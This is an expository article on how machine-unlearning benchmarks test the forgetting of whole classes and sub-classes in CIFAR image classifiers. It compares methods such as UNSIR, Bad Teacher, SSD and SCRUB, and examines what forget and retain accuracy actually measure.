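# Forgetting whole classes and sub-classes from image classifiers: how the benchmarks work and what they measure

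## Background: what it means for a classifier to forget

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model. It is needed when the model's owner finds out after training that some of the data should not have been included. Training a new model on the remaining data solves the problem but takes about as long as the first training run. Most unlearning methods instead edit the existing model, aiming for nearly the same result in a fraction of the time.

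Much of the testing of forgetting methods uses image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The usual test is to make the network forget every airplane, or every baby. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) explains that whole classes are practical to work with because the labels make it easy to check the result by measuring accuracy. How reliable that check is depends on where in the network the change took place.

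### From image to label

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels enters the network as 3,072 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Layer after layer transforms these numbers, and the last layer but one produces a vector called the representation. In a well-trained network, images of the same class tend to have similar representations. Gao and colleagues write φ for all the layers up to this point. The final layer is linear, and it turns the representation φ(x) of an image x into one score per class:

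f(x) = Wφ(x) + b

The matrix W has one row of weights for each class, and b holds one constant for each class. To get the score for "airplane", the network multiplies the airplane row with the representation, entry by entry, adds up the products and adds the airplane constant. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, which serve as a measure of the network's confidence. Training adjusts the weights in φ, W and b together to lower the loss, a number that is large when the correct class gets a low probability.

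An easy way to stop the network from answering "airplane" is therefore to delete the airplane row from W. Nine scores remain, the label can never come up again, and φ computes the same representations as before. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019), an early paper on unlearning in deep networks, included this method as a baseline called "hiding". On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network with the deleted row got every image of the forgotten class wrong, and so did a network retrained without that class. On the full test set, the two had error rates of 21.0% and 21.1%.

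### The task in symbols

The notation of Golatkar and colleagues has stayed in use with small changes. The training set D consists of N images x_i with their labels y_i. The forget set D_f is the part of D whose influence has to go, and the retain set D_r is everything else. If A stands for the training procedure and θ for the weights of a network, three models matter, written here as in *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026), a study of unlearning as a cure for wrong labels:

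- the original model, θ_o = A(D)
- the retrained model, θ_r = A(D_r)
- the unlearned model, θ_u = U(θ_o, D_f, D_r), where U is the unlearning method

The aim is for the unlearned model θ_u to behave like the retrained model θ_r, but researchers define this differently. *Forget or Fine-tune?* requires the unlearned model's outputs to follow the same distribution as the retrained model's. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) requires the unlearned model to resemble the retrained model on the forgotten class, but only to remain useful on the retain set. Suppose cats are a retained class, and the unlearned model mistakes them for dogs as often as the retrained model mistakes them for deer. The unlearned model could then meet the second requirement but not the first.

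Retraining from scratch on D_r is a form of exact unlearning, because the forget set plays no part in producing the weights. Other exact methods require less computation. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) describes one that divides the data among several models, so that only the models trained on the deleted images need retraining. This works well for a single photograph, but a whole class would normally be spread across all the shares, so every model would need retraining.

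Approximate unlearning changes θ_o directly and accepts some difference from θ_r. Graves and colleagues show with a small example why the difference is hard to avoid. Suppose a network trains on three batches of images, one after another, and the owner later subtracts the weight change that the middle batch caused. The result differs from the network that the other two batches alone would have produced, because the last batch's change depended on weights that the middle batch had altered.

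### Why remove data at all

Much of the early motive for making classifiers forget came from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased, and Graves and colleagues argue that deleting the stored files is not enough if a model has already trained on them. An attacker may be able to use the model to tell whether a particular record was in the training set, or to reconstruct roughly what a class looks like. *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning* (Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that has to remove one user from a face recognition model. Each person is a class in that model, so the request covers a whole class.

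Other requests to forget data have nothing to do with privacy. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) lists outdated examples, outliers, wrong labels, data poisoned by an attacker and data with harmful biases. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, a filter selects images whose labels look wrong, and these become the forget set.

The reason for forgetting affects what counts as success. When the aim is to remove a bias, Kurmanji and colleagues want the highest possible error on the forget set, since the model should never repeat the labels it learned there. For privacy, they want the error to be only as high as that of the retrained model, because a conspicuous failure on certain images can reveal that someone had them deleted. The standard image collections stand in for all of these cases, although some of their contents, such as pictures of frogs, raise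 no privacy concerns. It is not always clear which case a benchmark score is meant to represent.

### The CIFAR images

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by labelling subsets of a larger collection, 80 million tiny images. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky stresses in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that the classes do not overlap, and that neither "automobile" nor "truck" includes pickup trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes. Each image has a fine label, such as "baby", and a coarse label, such as "people". The coarse labels form 20 superclasses of five classes each. Researchers who train on only the coarse labels call the dataset CIFAR-20 or CIFARSuper20.

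| Labels | Classes | Training images per class | Test images per class | One class as a share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 1% |
| CIFAR-20 | 20 | 2,500 | 500 | 5% |

The superclasses vary in how closely their classes resemble each other. "People" consists of baby, boy, girl, man and woman, which look much alike at this resolution, while one of the two vehicle superclasses groups rockets with lawn-mowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors. Krizhevsky notes that mushrooms are not really fruit or vegetables and that bears are not really carnivores.

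The number of test images per class also limits how finely a score can distinguish between methods. A CIFAR-100 class has 100 test images, so one image changes the forget accuracy by 1 percentage point, compared with 0.1 points on CIFAR-10.

### A class, or images picked at random

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, distinguish class-wise forgetting, in which D_f contains every training image of the chosen classes, from random-subset forgetting, in which D_f may draw on many classes. On CIFAR-10, forgetting one class removes 5,000 images, and so does their random-subset task. But they describe the images of a class as tightly clustered among the representations, and randomly chosen images as scattered among similar ones that stay in the retain set.

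When Golatkar and colleagues removed 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class and retrained the network, it misclassified 19.3% of those images, not far above its 14.6% error on the test set, because it had still trained on the rest of the class. When they removed the whole class, the retrained network's error on it was 100%. If a network trains on no airplanes, nothing in its training teaches it to give "airplane" the highest score, and every training image pushes that score down.

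For a whole class, the retrained model's error is already the highest possible, so the privacy motive and the bias motive call for the same forget accuracy. They call for different accuracies with random images and with sub-classes, such as the babies within "people", where the retrained model may still label many of the forgotten images correctly. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, tested one method on all of these tasks, but their random forget set had only 100 images, a fiftieth of the number Li and colleagues used. Results for "random forgetting" from different papers may therefore describe very different requests.

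### The methods

Nine approximate methods come up again and again in tests of class forgetting. All of them start from the original model.

- Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set alone, in the hope that the network loses what it no longer practises.
- Negative gradient changes the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set, and the variant NegGrad+ adds ordinary training on the retain set.
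- Random labels, which many papers call Amnesiac, replaces the labels of the forget images with random ones and trains on the altered data for a short while.
- UNSIR, from Tarun and colleagues, trains briefly on artificial noise patterns that maximise the model's error for the forget class, mixed with some retain images, and then repairs the damage with retain images only.
- Bad Teacher, from Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the forget images and the original model on the retain images.
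- Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), from Foster and colleagues, shrinks the weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole, with no further training.
- SCRUB, from Kurmanji and colleagues, pushes the model's outputs away from those of the original model on forget images while keeping them close on retain images.
- SalUn, from *SalUn* (2023), finds the weights that most affect the loss on the forget set and changes only those, typically by training with random labels.
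- Boundary Shrink uses small adversarial changes to the forget images, meaning changes designed to mislead the network, to choose a wrong label for each one and then fine-tunes on those labels.

The name "Amnesiac" is used for two different methods, both proposed by Graves and colleagues. They used "Amnesiac Unlearning" for the method that records weight changes during training and later subtracts the relevant ones, and called their relabelling method simply "Unlearning". Foster and colleagues use "amnesiac" for the relabelling method, because it works without a record of weight changes.

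### What a benchmark consists of

To compare these methods, a researcher has to choose how to split the data, what reference to use, which scores to compute and how to rank the methods.

The split is simple when the model must forget a whole class. *Erase at the Core* (2026) divides both the training set and the test set by class, which gives four groups. If the class is airplanes in CIFAR-10, the training set has 5,000 forget images and 45,000 retain images, and the test set has 1,000 and 9,000. The "forget accuracy" in a paper may be measured on either the 5,000 training images or the 1,000 test images.

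Most papers use the retrained model as the reference, but other choices are possible. *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) instead aims for the accuracy of random guessing on the forgotten class, which is one divided by the number of classes. On CIFAR-10 that is 10%, while a retrained model scores zero, so a method that exactly matches one target misses the other by ten percentage points.

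Nearly all papers report forget accuracy and retain accuracy. Many add a membership inference attack, which uses the model's behaviour to infer whether an image was in the training set. Some also report the time the model needs to relearn the class or a comparison of representations.

The rule for ranking methods gets the least attention of the four, and changing it can reverse a result. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) removed one CIFAR-10 class from ResNet-18, a common image network. SCRUB and SSD both reached a forget accuracy of zero, with retain accuracies of 99.0% and 97.4%. The membership attack gave 40.2% for SCRUB, 4.9% for SSD and 26.3% for a retrained model. Yong and colleagues doubt that output scores are enough to judge forgetting, but they follow the common convention that a lower attack figure means stronger forgetting. That convention ranks SSD first, ahead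 of even the retrained model it is supposed to imitate. Ranking by closeness to the retrained model puts SCRUB ahead, because it is 13.9 points away and SSD is 21.4.

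## Forgetting one class or several

To test class forgetting on CIFAR-10, a researcher picks a class, such as deer, and makes all its training images the forget set. After applying the unlearning method, the researcher measures the network's accuracy on deer images and on the other nine classes, then compares both figures with those of a network retrained without deer.

Li and colleagues drew a single class at random, number 4, which is deer in CIFAR-10 and beaver in CIFAR-100. Other papers repeat the test for several classes and average the results. Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, tested all ten CIFAR-10 classes and every tenth class of CIFAR-100, and *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) uses the same selection. Each extra class needs its own retrained model, which takes another full training run.

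The amount of data to be forgotten depends on the size of the classes as well as their number. Forgetting 20 CIFAR-100 classes removes 20% of the training data, only twice as much as forgetting one CIFAR-10 class.

Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *UnAct*, fixed five classes per dataset before running any experiment and trained a separate ResNet-18 without each one. Their mean accuracies on test images were:

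| Dataset | Forgotten class, original model | Forgotten class, retrained model | Other classes, original model | Other classes, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.28% | 0.00% | 95.16% | 95.60% |
| CIFAR-20 | 88.96% | 0.00% | 85.15% | 85.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.00% | 0.00% | 77.31% | 77.71% |

### Why the retrained model scores zero

The zeros follow from the way classifiers train. Write z_k for the score that the network gives class k. The softmax probabilities are:

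p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is L = −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to each score is simple:

- for the correct class, ∂L/∂z_y = p_y − 1
- for every other class, ∂L/∂z_k = p_k

Training moves each score against its gradient, which raises the score of the correct class and lowers every other score in proportion to the probability the model gave that class. Horse images push the score for "horse" up, and all other images push it down. If the training set has no deer, every image pushes the score for "deer" down.

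At the start of training, each of the ten outputs has a probability of about 0.1. In a balanced batch from the nine remaining classes, "horse" is correct for one image in nine, so its average gradient is 0.1 − 0.111, or about −0.011, and its score rises slightly. "Deer" is never correct, so its average gradient is +0.1, about nine times as large, and its score falls. This gradient shrinks as the probability of "deer" approaches zero, but it stays positive.

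This concerns the images the network trains on, while the benchmark tests it on deer it has never seen. The effect carries over because the same weights produce the "deer" score for every image. The gradient for the deer row of the final layer is p_deer times the representation φ(x). In a ResNet-18 the entries of φ(x) cannot be negative, so each of these gradients lowers the weights in that row or leaves them unchanged. A deer photograph's representation has no negative entries either, so the lowered weights give it a low "deer" score too. This is not a strict proof, since a network can respond oddly to an unfamiliar image, but the retrained models of Muizz and colleagues scored zero every time.

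*Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called DELETE, based on the same observation. For each forget image, DELETE takes the original model's probabilities, sets the forgotten class's probability to zero and scales up the others until they sum to one. It then trains the model to produce these altered probabilities.

When a whole class is forgotten, the target accuracy on that class is 0%, not chance level, because a ten-class model retrained without that class learns not to predict its label.

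### UNSIR: forgetting without the forgotten images

Tarun and colleagues made the task harder by withholding the forget set from the method. In their face recognition example, the user wants the photographs deleted immediately, so the company cannot use them even to make the model forget. Their method, UNSIR, derives a substitute for these images from the original model.

It starts with an array of random numbers, N, the size of an image. With the network's weights frozen, it adjusts the numbers in N to minimise

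−L(N, y) + λ‖N‖

where L(N, y) is the classification loss when the label is the forget class y. Minimising the first term makes the loss as large as possible, so N becomes a pattern that the network is very sure does not belong to the class. The second term, with λ set to 0.1, keeps the pixel values small. Without it, Tarun and colleagues warn, the network would come to associate large pixel values with the forgotten class.

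The network then trains in two short steps. The "impair" step is one epoch (a single pass through the data) on a mix of the noise, labelled as the forget class, and some retain images. For CIFAR-10, it uses 1,000 images from each retained class. The high learning rate makes the new association overwrite the weights that recognised the forget class. This also makes the network worse at recognising the other classes, so a "repair" step trains it for one more epoch on the retain images alone. The whole procedure took less than four seconds for one CIFAR-10 class on ResNet-18.

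To forget several classes, UNSIR learns separate noise for each but still runs only one impair step and one repair step. Tarun and colleagues removed one, two, four and seven classes of CIFAR-10, and one, 20, 40 and 60 classes of CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, UNSIR and the retrained model both had a forget accuracy of zero throughout. They differed on the remaining classes:

| CIFAR-10 classes forgotten | Retain accuracy, original model | Retain accuracy, retrained model | Retain accuracy, UNSIR |
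|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.86% | 78.32% | 71.06% |
| 2 | 78.00% | 79.15% | 73.61% |
| 4 | 81.42% | 85.88% | 76.63% |
| 7 | 79.36% | 91.39% | 82.86% |

The retrained model's retain accuracy rises as more classes are forgotten, because telling three classes apart is easier than telling nine apart. Tarun and colleagues ask for a retain accuracy close to the original model's. When seven classes are forgotten, UNSIR's retain accuracy is 3.5 points above the original model's but 8.5 points below the retrained model's, a wider gap than when one class is forgotten.

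The simpler methods failed in different ways. Fine-tuning on retain images left forget accuracy at 24.6% when one class was to be forgotten and 77.7% when seven were, so it caused hardly any forgetting in the seven-class case. Negative gradient reduced forget accuracy on the seven classes to 0.2%, but its retain accuracy fell to 31.9%, slightly worse than guessing among the three remaining classes.

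Kodge and colleagues object that these networks were undertrained. They argue that networks memorise individual images mostly late in training, so stopping early makes for an unfair test of forgetting. Tarun and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 40 epochs, while Kodge and colleagues trained theirs for 350 before running UNSIR. On ResNet-18, which had reached 94.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, UNSIR left a mean forget accuracy of 10.9% over the ten classes, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. On VGG11, it was still zero. UNSIR's zero forget accuracy therefore depends at least partly on the model it starts from.

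### Is a little accuracy better than none?

Chundawat and colleagues compared their Bad Teacher method with UNSIR on one and two classes of CIFAR-10 and on one and 20 classes of CIFAR-100. Bad Teacher ran for one epoch with 30% of the retain data. These are the forget accuracies:

| Network and dataset | Classes forgotten | Original model | Retrained model | UNSIR | Bad Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
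| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 81.01% | 0% | 0% | 4.22% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 78.65% | 0% | 0% | 9.94% |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 91.02% | 0% | 0% | 9.16% |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 79.74% | 0% | 0% | 5.64% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 83.00% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 20 | 82.84% | 0% | 0% | 3.90% |
| MobileNetv2, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 90.00% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MobileNetv2, CIFAR-100 | 20 | 81.70% | 0% | 0% | 13.65% |

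Bad Teacher usually preserved accuracy on the other classes better than UNSIR did. With one CIFAR-10 class removed from ResNet-18, accuracy on the remaining classes was 78.46% for Bad Teacher, 71.06% for UNSIR and 78.32% for the retrained model.

Chundawat and colleagues present the remaining accuracy on the forgotten data as an advantage. The random teacher gives each of ten classes a probability of about 10%, so the model that imitates it should be right about a tenth of the time. They say this protects against "privacy exposure" better than an accuracy of zero would.

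The argument conflicts with the same paper's rule that an unlearning method should bring forget accuracy closer to the retrained model's, not simply reduce it. When whole classes are forgotten, the retrained model's forget accuracy is zero, so by that rule 13.65% is too high. The paper's example of a suspicious failure involves forgetting only part of a class. A model retrained without Boeing aircraft but with other airplanes would still label most Boeings as airplanes, so an unlearned model that never did would stand out. When the whole airplane class is forgotten, however, the retrained model would never answer "airplane".

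Random answers on a forgotten class can reveal that a model was not simply trained without it. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, retrained a ResNet-18 without automobiles and found that it mostly labelled them as trucks, whereas a model answering at random would spread them evenly over ten classes.

Random guessing also cannot account for all of the leftover accuracy. On CIFAR-100 a random teacher would be right about 1% of the time, well below the 3.90% and 13.65% for 20 classes. The method can also remove nearly all accuracy on a forgotten class. When Zhou and colleagues ran Bad Teacher with access to the retain set, the resulting model labelled only 0.3% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class's test images correctly, and its retain accuracy was within a quarter of a percentage point of the retrained model's. The figures in the table therefore look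 more like incomplete forgetting than a privacy feature.

### Choices that papers often leave unstated

Two papers can both report "forget accuracy after removing one class" but use different tests. One difference is whether the network keeps the output for the removed class. If "deer" is removed from a ten-class dataset, a retrained model with nine outputs cannot predict "deer", while one with ten outputs has to learn not to predict it. Forget accuracy is zero in both cases, but the choice affects retain accuracy, since a horse previously misclassified as a deer may get the right label once "deer" is unavailable.

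Accuracy on the forgotten class also depends on whether the images come from the training set or the test set. Zhou and colleagues report both. Without access to retain images, Bad Teacher labelled 1.98% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class's training images correctly, but 18.80% of its test images. The method had trained the model to get those training images wrong, and the effect only partly generalised to new images. Negative gradient had higher accuracy on the training images (11.12%) than on the test images (7.20%).

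If a paper doesn't say whether it measured forget accuracy on training or test images, the original model's score can suggest which it used. On CIFAR-100, Zhou and colleagues' original model correctly classified 100% of the forget class's training images and 67% of its test images. Chundawat and colleagues write forget accuracy as accuracy on D_f, which would mean training images, but their original models score between 79% and 91%, which suggests that they used test images.

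Methods also differ in the data they may use. UNSIR can use some retain images but no forget images, while DELETE can use only the forget images. Muizz and colleagues studied requests that come with only a few images of the class. Their method, UnAct, finds the channels in the last block of ResNet-18 that respond most strongly to those images. It multiplies the weights into and out of these channels by a factor below one, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds.

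UnAct and SSD were each given five CIFAR-10 images and tested on the whole class. Each method's score was the sum of its gaps to the retrained model in retain and forget accuracy. The total was 0.21 points for UnAct and 89.85 for SSD, although SSD also had information computed from the entire training set. Retuning SSD for five images reduced its total only to 87.5. With so few images, SSD either barely forgot the class or ruined the network, depending on the class. A ruined network can also have a forget accuracy of zero, so forget accuracy means little without retain accuracy.

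### Several classes in one request

Recent papers remove different numbers of classes in their multi-class tests. Zhou and colleagues remove two, five, ten or 20 randomly chosen classes from CIFAR-100. Gao and colleagues remove three classes from CIFAR-10, or ten classes from CIFAR-100 that make up two superclasses. *Source-Free Class Relearning* removes at most two classes from either dataset.

Zhou and colleagues found that most methods did worse as the number grew. None of the unlearning methods in this comparison could use retain images, and the accuracies are for CIFAR-100 test images:

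| Method | Forget accuracy, 1 class | Retain accuracy, 1 class | Forget accuracy, 20 classes | Retain accuracy, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0% | 77.64% | 0% | 80.35% |
| DELETE | 0% | 76.57% | 1.20% | 79.30% |
| Random labels | 1.00% | 66.99% | 4.45% | 59.35% |
| Negative gradient | 0% | 70.66% | 3.10% | 40.60% |
| Boundary Shrink | 0% | 68.46% | 3.90% | 61.90% |
| Bad Teacher | 3.00% | 71.38% | 3.10% | 55.07% |
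| SalUn | 3.00% | 59.73% | 6.05% | 62.31% |

The larger loss is in retain accuracy. A method that trains only on forget images has no retain images to help preserve accuracy on the other classes, and forgetting 20 classes instead of one means training towards wrong answers on 20 times as many images. DELETE, whose targets preserve the original model's relative probabilities for the other classes, stayed about one point below the retrained model in both cases.

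Gao and colleagues let methods use the retain set, and for most methods the number of forgotten classes made little difference. When that number rose from one to ten on CIFAR-100, random labels, SalUn, SCRUB and NegGrad+ all kept forget accuracy below 0.4%, and their retain accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. UNSIR's forget accuracy rose from 3.8% to 14.6%. Forget accuracy rose from 0% to 55.6% for the method of Kodge and colleagues, which removes the directions in the network's activations that are specific to the forgotten classes. Kodge and colleagues had reported low forget accuracy after removing the five classes of one CIFAR-100 superclass.

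Forgetting many classes at once is harder than forgetting one for some methods, but not all. It is clearly harder without retain images, and some methods that work well on a single class fail on ten.

An average over many classes also hides how accuracy varies between them. If Bad Teacher's 13.65% on 20 CIFAR-100 classes refers to their 2,000 test images, the model got 273 of them right. Those could be spread evenly, at about 14 images per class, or they could all come from three classes that the model barely forgot, while it forgot the other 17 completely. In a face recognition model, the second outcome would mean that three people's requests to be forgotten had failed.

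### One request after another

In practice, requests to forget classes are likely to arrive at different times. Kodge and colleagues distinguish one-shot forgetting, which removes all the classes at once, from sequential forgetting, which runs the method again on a model it has already edited. Tarun and colleagues tried three requests in a row on CIFAR-10 and saw little deterioration, but longer sequences have produced worse results.

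Muizz and colleagues tested five forgetting requests in a row. By the fifth, SSD's forget accuracy was above 50% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-20, even though SSD had brought it down to zero for single classes. UnAct kept forget accuracy at 2.7% or lower, but its retain accuracy on CIFAR-20 fell to 70.1%, compared with 85.7% for SSD. On CIFAR-100, Muizz and colleagues consider SSD the better choice.

*Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026) describes a test in which a model forgets three CIFAR-100 classes in each of three rounds, repeated with three different selections of classes. With only one of its three components, the paper's method scored 0.87 after the first round and 0.61 after the second (higher is better). The full method scored 0.99 both times, so a test with only one round would have shown a much smaller difference.

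Sequential tests need an extra score because a model can forget each new class but start recognizing earlier ones again. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) reports one forget accuracy for the newest class and another for all the classes forgotten so far. It removes CIFAR-10 classes one at a time from a small convolutional network until one is left. Several baseline methods either retained traces of the forgotten classes or lost much of their accuracy on the others. For the models that avoided both problems, retain accuracy rose from about 89% after the first round to 100% after the ninth, when only one class remained. Retain accuracy can thus rise from round to round even if the method preserves nothing better, so each round needs its own retrained model for comparison.

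## Forgetting a sub-class inside a broader class

A request to forget can cover a sub-class narrower than any label the network gives. Suppose a network sorts photographs into broad groups such as people, fish and trees, and its owner has to remove every photograph of a baby. The label "people" has to stay because the training set still contains boys, girls, men and women. CIFAR-100 suits this test because each image has both a fine label and a coarse one.

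### How the CIFAR-20 test works

Chundawat and colleagues set up a version of this test that several later papers follow. With babies as the forget set, it has five steps:

1. Train a network on all 50,000 training images, using only the 20 superclass labels. This is the original model.
2. Put the 500 training images of babies in the forget set. The retain set then has 49,500 images, and 2,000 of them show other people.
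3. Train a second network on the retain set alone to get the retrained model.
4. Apply an unlearning method to the original model.
5. Check how often each model labels the 100 test images of babies "people", and how accurate it is on the other images.

The fine labels only determine which images are in the forget set. No network outputs "baby", and the correct label for a baby photograph is "people" both before and after forgetting. Forget accuracy is therefore the share of baby photographs that a model labels "people".

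The forget set contains the same 500 images a researcher would use to forget "baby" as one of 100 classes. Chundawat and colleagues consider the sub-class version harder because the method has to forget one group of images without harming the model's performance on others that look very similar.

### Why the target is no longer zero

If a whole class is removed from the training data, every remaining image trains the model to lower that class's score. If only babies are removed from the "people" class, 47,500 of the remaining images lower the "people" score, but the other 2,000 raise it because they are labelled "people". The retrained model learns what people look like from those 2,000 images and is first given images of babies in the test.

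The model's answer depends on the "people" row of weights in its final layer. Even when trained without babies, the model learns large weights in that row for the features that boys, girls, men and women share. If a photograph of a baby activates those features, it will get a high "people" score.

*MeGU* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) describes this overlap with sets. If P_i and P_j are the sets of features belonging to concepts i and j, then P_i ∩ P_j contains their shared, or "associated", features, and P_i \ P_j contains those unique to i. Removing the photographs of babies removes the evidence for features unique to babies, but the photographs of boys and girls still teach the network the shared ones. This is a simplification, since a network does not keep its features in separate lists, but it shows why a retrained model can recognise something it never trained on.

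The Boeing example of Chundawat and colleagues depends on the same overlap. A network that has forgotten Boeings but not other aircraft should label Boeings "airplane" about as often as it correctly labels other airplanes that were not in its training set. If it instead labels every Boeing "mushroom" or "sea", its errors are more consistent than they would be for other unfamiliar airplanes. The argument is that the network must still have information that distinguishes Boeings from those airplanes, and is using it to give wrong answers. Such conspicuous errors could also reveal which images the owner had removed, a risk known as the Streisand effect.

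The argument is convincing for a network that is always wrong about Boeings and nearly always right about other airplanes, because it must distinguish the two to do that. It is weaker when the unlearned model's accuracy on the sub-class is only moderately below the retrained model's. If a retrained model labels 82% of babies "people" and an unlearned model labels only 70% that way, the unlearned model may have become worse at recognising young faces in general.

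### What retrained models score

Chundawat and colleagues tested five sub-classes, and Foster and colleagues used the same five. Both groups trained a ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. The table gives the retrained models' forget accuracy and the remaining classes in each superclass.

| Forgotten sub-class | Classes left in its superclass | ResNet-18, Chundawat and colleagues | Vision Transformer, Chundawat and colleagues | ResNet-18, Foster and colleagues | Vision Transformer, Foster and colleagues |
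|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | lawn-mower, streetcar, tank, tractor | 3% | 9% | 10.74% | 22.26% |
| Mushroom | apple, orange, pear, sweet pepper | 4% | 4% | 10.48% | 26.57% |
| Lamp | clock, computer keyboard, telephone, television | 14% | 13% | 22.95% | 34.55% |
| Baby | boy, girl, man, woman | 82% | 92% | 80.03% | 93.23% |
| Sea | cloud, forest, mountain, plain | 83% | 85% | 91.47% | 95.12% |

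The most likely explanation for the spread is that some sub-classes resemble the rest of their superclass more than others do. Babies have faces and skin tones like those of older children and adults. Photographs of the sea and of plains often show a band of sky above a flat surface. Rockets look little like tractors or tanks because they are tall and narrow, have no visible wheels and usually appear against the sky. At 32 by 32 pixels, a rocket on its launch pad may look more like a skyscraper, which belongs to another superclass. Mushrooms are unusual members of "fruit and vegetables", and lamps vary so much in shape that a few may look like other household devices. Neither paper measured these resemblances, but the same two sub-classes are far above the other three in both sets of results.

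The original model's accuracy also matters, because it shows how much there is to forget. In the ResNet-18 results of Chundawat and colleagues, the original model labelled 82% of rockets correctly and the retrained model 3%, a drop of 79 percentage points. For babies the drop was only 11 points, from 93% to 82%, and for the Vision Transformer of Foster and colleagues it was about three points, from 96.44% to 93.23%. An unlearning method that did nothing to that Vision Transformer would therefore come within about three points of the retrained model's accuracy, which would look like a success in most tables of results.

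### Different training, different targets

The two papers give different targets for the rocket sub-class on ResNet-18, 3% in one and 10.74% in the other. A method that reached 10% would nearly match the second target but be seven points above the first.

Chundawat and colleagues started from pretrained weights and trained for only five epochs with the Adam optimiser, using a learning rate of 0.001 for the final layer and 0.0001 for the others. Foster and colleagues also used Adam, but started at a learning rate of 0.1, reduced it in steps and stopped training early. Their retrained ResNet-18 models reached about 81.5% accuracy on the retained classes, compared with about 85.5% for Chundawat and colleagues' models.

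Some networks labelled more rockets as vehicles than others did, but it is doubtful that this was because they were less accurate and drew coarser distinctions. Foster and colleagues' Vision Transformers were far more accurate than either set of ResNet-18 models, yet they labelled more rockets as vehicles. The papers changed several things at once, so their results don't show which change affected the target. The images used for pretraining may also have included rockets or babies, in which case the "retrained" model would have learned something about the sub-class before the test began.

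*Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a third training procedure, 100 epochs of stochastic gradient descent with the learning rate cut at epochs 80 and 90. Forget accuracy for its retrained ResNet-18 was 3.04% on the rocket training images and 1.60% on the rocket test images. For sea, the figures were 80.08% and 83.60%. The training and test figures are similar because the retrained model was not trained on any images of the forgotten sub-class. These targets are close to those of Chundawat and colleagues, despite the very different training.

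### When the labels, the images and the request do not match

In the tests so far, the images supplied with a request are exactly the ones the network should forget. Zhu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*, point out that this may not hold for real requests. They separate three things that whole-class tests treat as one: the labels the network gives, the images supplied with the request, and the concept the network should forget.

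They supply the images of boys and girls in every case and vary the other two:

| Case | Labels the network gives | Images supplied | Concept to forget | Retrained model's accuracy on the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All matched | 100 classes | boy, girl | boy, girl | 0% |
| Model mismatch | 20 superclasses | boy, girl | boy, girl | 88.22% |
| Target mismatch | 100 classes | boy, girl | people | 0% |
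| Data mismatch | 20 superclasses | boy, girl | people | 0% |

The first case is ordinary class forgetting. Model mismatch is the CIFAR-20 test with two sub-classes removed instead of one. Its target is high because babies, men and women remain in the training data. In the last two cases, the request is broader than the images supplied with it. For example, someone might report photographs of boys and girls when the owner wants the network to forget all people. For these cases, the retrained model is trained without any images of people.

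Two levels of labels allow eight combinations. Zhu and colleagues leave out two in which the supplied images cover more than the concept, because they consider such requests impractical. They treat two others as equivalent or similar to the all-matched case.

They then ran standard unlearning methods on a ResNet-18 in all four cases. These are the accuracies on the training images of the concept:

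| Method | All matched | Model mismatch | Target mismatch | Data mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0% | 88.22% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.67% | 92.67% | 58.18% | 82.62% |
| Random labels | 1.00% | 80.11% | 58.89% | 89.78% |
| Negative gradient | 1.33% | 6.78% | 21.38% | 6.00% |
| Boundary Shrink | 12.88% | 18.11% | 40.44% | 15.38% |

All four methods came fairly close to the target in the all-matched case, but none did so in every case. With target mismatch, fine-tuning failed because the remaining data still contained three of the five classes of people (babies, men and women) under their own labels, so further training kept them in the network. A network that forgot boys and girls but still recognised nearly all the other people would score a little under 60%, as fine-tuning and random labels did.

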